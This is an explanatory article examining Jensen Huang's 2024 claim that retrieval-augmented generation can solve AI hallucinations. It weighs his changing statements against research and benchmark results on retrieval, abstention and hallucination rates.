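# Jensen Huang's 2024 claim that AI hallucinations can be solved by looking up every answer

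## What Huang said, and how looking up the answer is meant to work

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A likely sentence can still be false, and these models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Researchers call this hallucination. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told reporters that the problem could be solved by requiring the system to look up every answer before giving it. He has discussed the problem several times since, with varying remedies and degrees of confidence.

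### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. The Eiffel Tower's height shows how these two errors differ. A new radio antenna raised the tower from 324 metres to 330 in March 2022. Suppose someone asks a system how tall the tower is, and it searches the web and finds a page from 2019. If it answers "324 metres", it has made a factual error, because the answer matches the page but is false. If the model instead writes "330 metres", a figure it picked up in training, and cites the page, it has made a faithfulness error, because the answer is true but the page does not support it.

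For one question about a tower, the second answer is better, and most people would prefer it. But if a system's citations often fail to support its text, the reader cannot tell which answers happen to be right. This is why engineers care about grounding, which means tying each statement in an answer to evidence that someone can check. They also care about abstention, where the system declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that answers only from what it learned in training, without searching, is working closed-book.

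### From question to cited answer

The method Huang had in mind is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The preparation starts before anyone asks anything. Engineers split a collection of documents into short passages, and a program converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the question about the Eiffel Tower comes in, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers lie closest. (Many products send a query to an ordinary web search engine instead, or do both.)

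This first search is fast and rough. It might return the tower's official site, an encyclopedia article, the 2019 page with the old height and a page about the half-size replica in Las Vegas. A second, slower model then compares each result with the question and reorders the list. If all goes well, the official site moves to the top and the page about the replica drops out. The system pastes the best few passages into the prompt (the text the language model receives), along with an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. The model writes "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall" and attaches a link.

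The last step is still word prediction. Having the right passage in the prompt makes the right answer much more likely, but does not guarantee that the model will use the passage.

The name comes from Patrick Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Their system did not bet everything on one passage. In one version, for a question x and a possible answer y, it computed

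p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the few best passages z. The first factor is the weight that the search component gives to a passage, and the second is the probability that the model would write the answer y with that passage in front of it. An answer that several relevant passages support therefore scores higher than one that appears in a single doubtful passage. Most later products drop the sum and put all the passages into one prompt, but the division of labour between searching and writing is the same.

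In an experiment directly relevant to Huang's claim, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and a 2018 copy, and asked the system who held each post. With the 2016 copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When they mismatched the copy and the year, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. Switching the documents changed the system's answers without any retraining of the model.

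### The exchange of 19 March 2024

Huang made his remarks about hallucination at a press conference the day after his keynote speech at GTC, Nvidia's annual developer conference. Fierce Electronics described it as a separate event with hundreds of international reporters, though some retellings place the remarks in the keynote. Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA CEO* (2024) gives the date as 19 March and the location as the Signia by Hilton hotel in San Jose.

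The fullest account of the session is *On-site Interview with Huang Renxun*, an unsigned write-up of some twenty questions and answers that uses the Mandarin form of Huang's name. It is a rough translation, in which Huang advises people to become "timely" engineers where he presumably said "prompt". Its content is more reliable than its wording. In the answer about artificial general intelligence (AGI), it gives Huang's proposed test score as above 80%, and the long verbatim quotation in Fierce Electronics also has 80%. Several other reports give the figure as 8%. They probably copied this error from one another or from a common source, so their agreement about the hallucination answer is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reports would be.

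According to *On-site Interview with Huang Renxun*, a reporter asked whether hallucinations could be solved, given that some critical tasks require 100% correctness. That standard is much more demanding than improvement alone.

Huang first said that the system should look up every answer, and called this retrieval-augmented generation. Wallstreetcn's *Huang Renxun* (2024) adds that he compared it to basic media literacy, in which a reader checks where a claim comes from and compares the source with what is already known. If any of the source is wrong, the reader discards it and moves on to the next. Maruccia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence* describes much the same procedure, except that the system discards the answer instead of the source.

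He also wanted the system to compare possible answers before choosing one. "The AI shouldn't just answer; it should do research first," he said, as quoted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024). In the translated account, he calls such a system a research assistant. For critical questions, such as health advice, he suggested checking several resources and known factual sources against one another. He also mentioned extra guardrails, restrictions on what the system may output. Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable* also reports that the system should be able to admit that it does not know the answer, that it cannot find a consensus, or that the question concerns the future.

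The "rule" was a small procedure, and a more sensible one than the headlines implied. The step of testing sources against known truths is puzzling, because a system with a reliable stock of such truths could answer from that stock. In practice the step has to mean something weaker, such as comparing the sources with each other or favouring publishers with a good reputation. That would probably catch the 2019 page about the Eiffel Tower, but not a mistake that every source had copied from the same place.

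Huang's rule is also in some tension with what he told the same reporters about the future of computing. "In the future, almost all of our computing experience will be generative," he said at a press briefing that week (SiliconANGLE, 2024). He meant that computers would increasingly create content on the spot and fetch less of it from storage. According to the translated account, he illustrated this by saying that if he had to run to his office every time someone asked him a question, he would waste time and energy. The two positions are compatible, since a model can fetch a document and then generate an answer from it. But his rule does require something like running to the office before every answer, which takes time and computation.

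### Three readings of "solvable"

A good argument for the rule is that reading a fact is easier than recalling it. A closed-book model has to reconstruct a fact from what it retained in training, and it retains less about rare or recent facts. If the right page is in the prompt, the model can read the fact there. The experiment with the two copies of Wikipedia shows how far documents can replace memory.

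Citations reduce how much the user has to take on trust. Anyone can follow a link and confirm the height of a tower in a few seconds. In *NVIDIA GTC 2024*, Crouse (2024) describes an example shown at the conference, an assistant that answered questions about a video and pointed to the moments in the transcript that its answers came from. If the search finds nothing, or the sources contradict each other, the system is supposed to abstain rather than guess.

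Together these measures leave fewer ways for a hallucination to reach the user. A false height gets through only if the search misses the good page or returns a bad one, or if the model departs from the page it was given. The system must also fail to detect the error, and the user must fail to check the answer. Researchers have doubted that these safeguards are as reliable, or as independent of one another, as this argument requires, but it does make some version of Huang's claim plausible.

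The most modest reading of Huang's claim is that retrieval reduces hallucination, meaning that the same model makes fewer false or unsupported statements with search than without it. Researchers can test this by running the model both ways on the same questions and counting those statements.

A bolder reading is that retrieval makes hallucinations rare in ordinary use. Testing that requires a hallucination rate, not just a comparison, and the rate depends heavily on whether it is a share of statements or of answers. Suppose one statement in a hundred is false and a typical answer contains twenty statements. If the errors fall independently, about 18% of answers contain at least one.

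On the boldest reading, retrieval makes AI dependable where errors are unacceptable, so a doctor or a lawyer could act on an answer without checking it. This is the reading the reporter asked about. A low average error rate is not enough for it, because the remaining errors must also be harmless or come with a warning. If retrieval cut the share of wrong answers from 20% to 2%, that would be a great success on the modest reading and perhaps a success on the bolder one. But a hospital that asked the system a thousand questions about drug doses each day would still get twenty wrong answers and have no way to identify them.

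Huang did not say which of these he meant. In the accounts of the session, he gave no date for solving hallucination and no way to tell when it had been solved. This is a little surprising, because he was strict about this when discussing AGI. He asked reporters to define AGI "so that every one of us knows when we have arrived", as Fierce Electronics quoted him, and he proposed a battery of exams with a passing score.

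Other technology leaders made similar forecasts in 2023 and 2024, some of them riskier than Huang's. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected them to be much less of a problem within a year and a half to two years.

### What Huang said later

Huang sounded less confident eight months later. In a November 2024 interview at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, he said people still had to decide for themselves whether an answer was hallucinated. The goal was a point where "the answer that you get, you largely trust", and he thought the industry was "several years away from being able to do that". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* reports the remarks at length, and ITC.ua (2024) covered them on 25 November.

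Huang's remedy had also changed. In the reported remarks, he talked about training and about letting models work through a problem step by step before they answer, but not about looking things up. In the meantime, he said, the industry had to keep increasing its computation. He was also giving a longer timetable for a lower target, since "largely trust" is a softer standard than 100% correctness. He may have regarded looking up facts and judging whether an answer makes sense as separate problems, but someone who had heard only the March answer would not have expected the wait.

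At the start of 2026, on the No Priors podcast episode *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026), Huang said he was pleased with the progress made in 2025 on grounding, reasoning and connecting models to search. He thought the industry had "addressed one of the biggest skeptical responses of AI", namely hallucination. He also praised routers, which sit in front of a model and send it off to do research when confidence in an answer is low. This differs from his 2024 rule, which had the system look up every answer. A router has only the doubtful answers looked up, so it depends on correctly identifying which ones are doubtful, and a mistake made with high confidence goes unchecked.

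Huang made his strongest statement a month later, in a CNBC interview on 6 February 2026: "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* called this untrue. It argued that hallucinations are a by-product of the way language models work with probabilities, and that no breakthrough had removed them. If Huang were right, it added, companies could fully automate legal advice and deploy AI-written code without review, and patients could get diagnoses without a doctor. In The Decoder's view, even a model that could reliably flag its own uncertainty would be transformative, but no such model existed yet, which, if correct, is a problem for the routers too.

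The Decoder allowed that Huang may have misspoken and meant that models hallucinate much less, or so rarely that people barely notice. That seems the most likely explanation for an offhand remark on television. But both readings are weaker than a claim that AI is dependable, and the difference matters most to the people who would have to decide whether to keep checking the output.

Huang had a commercial interest in what he said. He used the CNBC interview mainly to defend roughly $660 billion of planned spending on data centres, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026), and much of that money goes on Nvidia's chips. Searching and step-by-step reasoning both use more computation than answering from memory, and at the 2024 conference Nvidia was promoting its own software for retrieval-augmented generation. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to prefer measurements to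 his impressions.

Huang (2026) made a more modest claim in his essay *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, which Nvidia published on 10 March. He wrote, "Hallucinations dropped. Grounding improved dramatically," but gave no figures.

Later that month an interviewer asked him what had caused the change. Early generative AI "hallucinated a lot and so we had to ground it", Huang answered in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), and "the way to ground it is reasoning, reflection, retrieval, search". He added that none of the rest would have been possible without reasoning. This overstates the history, since Lewis and colleagues had a working retrieval system in 2020 without a reasoning model, but it is more persuasive as an account of what makes retrieval useful. The 2020 system searched once and used whatever came back. A model that reasons before it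 answers can use the 2019 date on the page about the Eiffel Tower to infer that the figure may be out of date, then search again.

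## Why researchers doubted that retrieval would be enough

Retrieval was already a popular proposal for reducing hallucinations before Huang endorsed it. On 24 February 2024, less than four weeks before Huang's press conference, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay against the idea. He was responding to other optimists, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had pointed to retrieval in the *Wall Street Journal* as a guard against hallucinations, but his objections apply equally to Huang's rule.

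Marcus argued largely from examples. Bing Copilot is a Microsoft chatbot generally believed to use retrieval. When Simon Au-Yong, an entrepreneur, asked it to describe him, it cited a YouTube playlist that did not exist. When he asked about his own views on a video generator, the text was accurate, but three of the links led to pages about other people called Simon. Richard Self, a lecturer at the University of Derby, asked a similar system about his own biography. It invented references, and in one case it found relevant sources about him and then described the whole story as fiction.

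A critic's collection of failures cannot show how often failures happen. But Marcus's forecast was fairly moderate. He accepted the modest reading of Huang's claim, that retrieval "may reduce hallucinations somewhat," but rejected the boldest one because he thought retrieval would not come close to eliminating them.

Marcus also passed on a more general objection from Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University. Davis argued that a reliable system would need a tool that could determine, very accurately, whether the model's output agrees with a trustworthy text. Marcus saw no reason to think that such a tool existed, or that building one would be easier than building AGI. The comparison with AGI seems too strong, since checking a sentence against a paragraph is a narrow task and an imperfect checker could still catch many errors. But Davis's requirement is a problem for Huang's rule,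 because the rule depends on comparing texts at almost every step.

### Where a search can go wrong

The height of the Eiffel Tower is easy to look up because the question and the right page use the same words. But a tenant whose landlord has changed the locks may need a statute on unlawful eviction that never mentions locks. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists finding the law that governs the facts of a case among the hard kinds of search, along with finding legally similar earlier cases.

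*BRIGHT* (2024) is a benchmark of searches that require reasoning to find the right document. Given a coding problem, for instance, the system must find a solved problem that uses the same algorithm or data structure. The best search system at the time averaged 24.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards putting the right documents near the top of the first ten results. For questions like these, finding the right page can take much of the reasoning needed to answer the question, so looking it up first saves less work than it might seem.

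A basic retrieval system searches only once, so it also has no good way to recover if that search misses what it needs. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that the model cannot stop halfway through its answer to search for something better. The usual response is to let the model plan several searches and base each on the results of the last, which is close to what Huang described in 2026. This helps, but Mishra and colleagues warn that errors can build up over such a loop, since a mistaken early conclusion affects what the system searches for next.

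Sometimes the search finds a relevant page that contains an error. An answer based on the 2019 page about the Eiffel Tower is faithful to the page and properly cited, but false. Huang's procedure would discard such a page only if the system detected the error.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, observe that each extra passage a model retrieves raises the chance of including a correct source, but also the chance of including one that contradicts it. The model may then merge the incompatible claims or rely on whichever passage came first. They built a system in which a smaller model records which answer each passage supports. Depending on how much the passages disagree, the system answers, explains the disagreement or abstains.

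On the ambiguous questions in the CRAG benchmark, the hallucination rate fell from 45.3% with an earlier self-correcting method to an estimated 34.8%. This partly supports Huang's suggestion that a system should admit when it cannot find a consensus. The experiment used Llama 3 models, which were old by 2026, so the drop is more informative than the rates themselves.

A passage can also be accurate, current and on topic without containing the answer. Suppose someone asks how tall the Eiffel Tower was in 1950, and the search returns only pages about its present height. The model should search again or abstain, but it may answer 330 metres because that figure appears in the prompt next to the tower's name.

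Finally, the model may have the right passage but fail to use it correctly. It may miss a fact in the middle of a long prompt, or restate a cautious claim as a firm one. Self's supposedly fictional biography seems to be an example.

### What models do with inadequate passages

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate search failures from reading failures. They called a set of passages sufficient if it contained enough information to support a plausible answer. The answer did not have to be true, so the 2019 page is sufficient for the question about the tower's height. The three pages in the 1950 example are not sufficient.

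They labelled 115 question-and-passage pairs by hand, judging the passages sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52. They chose hard cases in which even the insufficient passages often mentioned the right person or place. Five models then answered the questions, and another model graded each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. The table gives wrong answers and abstentions as shares of the questions in each group.

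| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

These are small groups of deliberately difficult questions, and the models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current system would perform. The pattern also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers to 2 of the 63 questions with sufficient passages and 19 of the 52 without, while GPT-4o gave 8 wrong answers in each group. Still, every model answered some questions wrongly even when the passages contained the necessary information, and better search alone would not have fixed those errors.

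Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when they had passages to read. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of this drop is intended, because a model with the right page should answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any passage makes a model more confident, even if the passage doesn't help.

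Their results for a small model, Mistral 7B, show why this matters. On 500 questions that required combining several facts, passages raised its share of correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. Its share of wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%, and most of the gain came out of abstentions, which dropped from 29.8% to 11.8%. Someone measuring accuracy would call this a triumph for retrieval, and someone counting hallucinations would hardly notice it. (On an easier set of questions, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%, so the modest reading of Huang's claim held up better there.)

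One fix is a checker that reads the passages before the system answers and makes it abstain if they are insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of the 115 pairs. Such a checker closely resembles the tool Davis wanted, and the result suggests that Marcus was too pessimistic about partial versions of that tool.

However, a system that declines to answer whenever the passages are insufficient also withholds answers that would have been correct. On standard test sets, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages, partly from memory and partly by lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the checker with the model's own confidence estimate. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share it got right by 2–10%.

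Training a model to abstain went worse. The researchers retrained Mistral on examples in which they had replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". On the harder questions, it then abstained about 2% of the time or less, down from 11.8% before. Huang was right to want a system that admits ignorance, but such a system is hard to build.

### How the errors add up

A simple formula combines the two kinds of failure:

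P(error) = P(miss) × P(wrong | miss) + P(hit) × P(wrong | hit)

Suppose that for 10% of questions, the search does not return the information needed, and that the model answers wrongly after 40% of these failed searches and 3% of the successful ones. It would then answer 6.7% of all questions wrongly (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.067). The 40% and 3% figures are invented, but they are close to what Joren and colleagues measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

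In this example, a tenth of the questions produce about 60% of the errors. Halving the misses would lower the total error rate to about 4.9%, and halving the wrong answers after a miss would lower it to 4.7%, so teaching the model to abstain would reduce errors about as much as a large improvement in search. Even with a perfect search, the error rate would still be 3%. That might be low enough for ordinary use, but not for the tasks the reporter asked about, which require 100% correctness.

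Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. In an answer with twenty independent statements, lowering the reliability of each from 99% to 98% raises the chance of at least one error from about 18% to about 33%. Errors in a real answer tend to cluster, since one bad source can spoil several statements. Clustering leaves more answers free of errors, but the answers that do have errors contain more of them.

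Huang's advice to check several sources works better when the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose three sources are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, and the system goes with the majority. At least two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. The majority would be wrong less often than that on a question with many possible wrong answers, because two mistaken sources would often disagree with each other. But if two of the sources copied the third, the system would still be wrong 10% of the time, and all three sources would support each wrong answer.

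Copying is common, as the misprinted AGI score in the coverage of Huang's own session suggests, and repetition can make a claim look better supported than it was. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims along chains of five small models, asking each for a "verified" summary but giving it no new evidence. In a chain of five different models, only 31% of the final versions still matched the original claim, and many had gained extra details. If a search found two of those summaries on separate pages, neither would add any evidence for the original claim.

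### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a stronger argument and offer a proof that no engineering could ever remove hallucination completely. They treat a language model as a computer program that learns from questions paired with their correct answers. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f. They define a model as hallucinating if, however many examples it trains on, it still answers at least one question differently from f.

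The proof adapts the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answers, f, so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) differs from h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

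Xu and colleagues prove that for any model, there is some possible set of truths it would fail to learn, and they build that set specifically to defeat the model. This is a narrower result than their title suggests, because the proof doesn't show that the facts of medicine or the heights of towers form such a set, and it gives no hallucination rate for the questions people ask. A model could be wrong about infinitely many possible questions and almost never receive one of them. The title of a later paper makes this distinction: *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

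More importantly for Huang's claim, Xu and colleagues call their theorem "inapplicable" to models that draw on outside knowledge, including through retrieval, because these models don't learn about the correct answers only from training examples. The proof depends on choosing the correct answers after seeing the model's answers. If the model can look up the correct answer on a page, changing that answer also changes the page, and therefore what the model says. Retrieval only works for truths that someone has written down and the search can find, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether it scales to real tasks.

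They also conclude that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations without outside help, for example by reasoning step by step. The theorem therefore does not rule out the remedy Huang proposed in March 2024. It is a stronger objection to the one he described that November, which did not include retrieval.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a counterexample to reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database were correct, the system would never hallucinate. This is roughly Huang's rule in its purest form, so the rule is coherent, but the system would decline most of what people would ask it.

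Kalai and colleagues' account of where hallucinations come from also supports retrieval, because a search can supply the rare facts that a model is likely to get wrong. A model learns common facts well because they recur in its training text, but a stranger's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. They show that, under certain assumptions, a model should hallucinate after its initial training on at least the share of such facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

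Researchers worry about how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with only a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose and tune their models. Adding search does not change the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds no clear answer.

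"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for an error in advance. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than t confident. When t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers and does better by abstaining.

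Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that some questions will remain impossible to answer by searching, however good search becomes, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. This resembles Huang's suggestion that a system should compare possible answers before choosing one, though the model compared its answers with each other and not with sources.

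Judging by their scores, the safeguard reduced wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from 44% to 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with the penalties for wrong answers stated in the questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

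## Do later models make fewer things up when they can search?

The simplest way to test Huang's claim is to ask a model the same questions with and without search. On short factual questions, search makes a large difference. SimpleQA, a popular test, has 4,326 such questions, each with a single undisputed answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5, gets 95.1% of them right with web search. The test itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%, which leaves little room for improvement. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5 what appear to be the same questions without search, it got 49% right. The two set-ups differed, but that can hardly explain a 46-point gap.

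A single page usually contains the whole answer to each of these questions, as with the one about the Eiffel Tower. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test models on questions more like those that professionals ask.

### Harder questions, with search off and on

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. The night before the alleged crime, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away, and the model must decide whether the witness can testify to this. Half of the research questions come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations. After each of the first two answers, a second model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes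 with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For the first three subjects, a program splits each answer into claims and looks for the source each one cites. It opens the full text, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. A judge model then checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

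Reading the full text matters because many of the errors are subtle. In one case, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The test's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A judge that saw only a search engine's short extract could easily have missed this error.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole answer and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

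Fan and colleagues tested two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with and without search. To save money, they used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. The table gives the share of claims that the judge marked as hallucinated. For programming, it gives the share of answers instead.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
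|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

This is good evidence for the modest reading of Huang's claim. Search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on research and medical questions by about two-thirds. But even in the best result, hallucinations were far from rare. At a rate of 30%, an answer with ten cited claims contains three hallucinated ones on average.

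In two of the eight comparisons, the model made things up more often with search: GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Opus 4.5 on programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance, especially as many of the claims come from the same conversations. It is safer to say that search did not help there than that it did harm.

Some of the large improvement comes from getting citations right, because without search the models had to cite sources from memory, which most human experts would also do badly. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. With search, GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real source, but about half the time the source did not support what it wrote.

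Fan and colleagues partly blame PDFs, because many research papers are available mainly in that format and the models could not open them from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus 4.5, which relied more on encyclopedic pages. This probably explains some of the difference between them. A researcher might still prefer to be pointed to the paper rather than an encyclopedic page.

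HalluHard mostly measures faithfulness errors, so its rates do not show how many statements were false. An answer that gave the Eiffel Tower's old height and cited the 2019 page for it would pass.

The results also bear on Huang's 2026 statement that reasoning made the other remedies possible. Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, and adding search lowered it to 38.2%. Search made the bigger difference, but Fan and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 with search and no reasoning, so it is unclear whether search alone would have worked as well. More reasoning did not reliably help. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5 stayed around 45% throughout. Models that reason for longer tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

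Long conversations were also a problem. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, because the model processes the whole conversation each time and uses its earlier mistakes as context. Programming was an exception. The hallucination rate fell over the course of those conversations, which usually narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

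Both companies have since released stronger models, and in HalluHard the stronger model in a family usually hallucinated less. Without search or reasoning, for example, GPT-5 had an average hallucination rate of 71.8%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.2. The best models of late 2026 would probably have a rate below 30%, but the February results aren't enough to reliably estimate how far below.

### When the model already has the document

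Researchers can isolate reading errors by giving the model the document and asking it to use nothing else. Any statement the document doesn't support is then a faithfulness error.

RAGTruth, published in 2024, is a collection of answers of this kind in which people marked every unsupported passage. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports that 943 of the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test portion (35%) contained at least one unsupported passage. One summary of a news story correctly reported that a woman could face 15 years in prison but added an arrest date that the source did not support. Another answer told the user to scroll to the "Default browser" section of a settings page, when the instructions called it "Web browser". These answers came from models that are now very old, so the 35% rate is little guide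 to current systems. But the errors are typical of the problem, because the model had the document and still changed a detail.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, keeps a public leaderboard of how often models add unsupported statements when they summarize a document. The leading models eventually bunched so closely at the top that the leaderboard could no longer separate them, a sign of real progress on those older, easier documents. Vectara then replaced the documents with a harder set, so a model's rate may be higher on the new set than on the old one even if the model has not become worse.

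Google's FACTS benchmark includes tests with a supplied document, with a search tool and with neither. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools helped, consistent with HalluHard's results. It also notes that Google designed the benchmark and that Google's model scored highest. Google kept some questions private to make it harder for developers to tune their models to them, and agreed to test other companies' models, but it still chose what to measure.

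### Progress without search

Models have also become much better at avoiding false answers when they cannot look anything up. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test covering fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

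In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. All but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, and the best scored only slightly above zero. About a year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a revised version that left out the questions that had become too easy.

Press coverage has focused on a different number. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". Most readers would take this to mean that about 4 in every 100 answers are false, but the rate has an unusual denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. The formula is

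hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 500 correctly and 21 wrongly, and declines the other 479. Its hallucination rate is 21/500, or 4.2%, although only 2.1% of its responses are wrong. A better-informed model that answers 800 correctly and 21 wrongly has a rate of 21/200, or 10.5%, even though it makes the same number of mistakes. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Voss avoids that last problem by comparing Carbon only with models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

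Voss's 4.2% also seems to apply to only one of Carbon's settings, probably a lower-effort one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Carbon at 11% on its high-effort setting and gives the lowest rate, 4%, to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

The published scores imply that Carbon, at high effort, answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and declined or partly answered the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its overall score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. That is a hallucination rate of nearly 70%, meaning that when Fable 5.1 did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining or partly answering.

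On these figures, Carbon is a better choice than Fable 5.1 whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.1 would be better for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, but Carbon would be much better for questions about drug doses.

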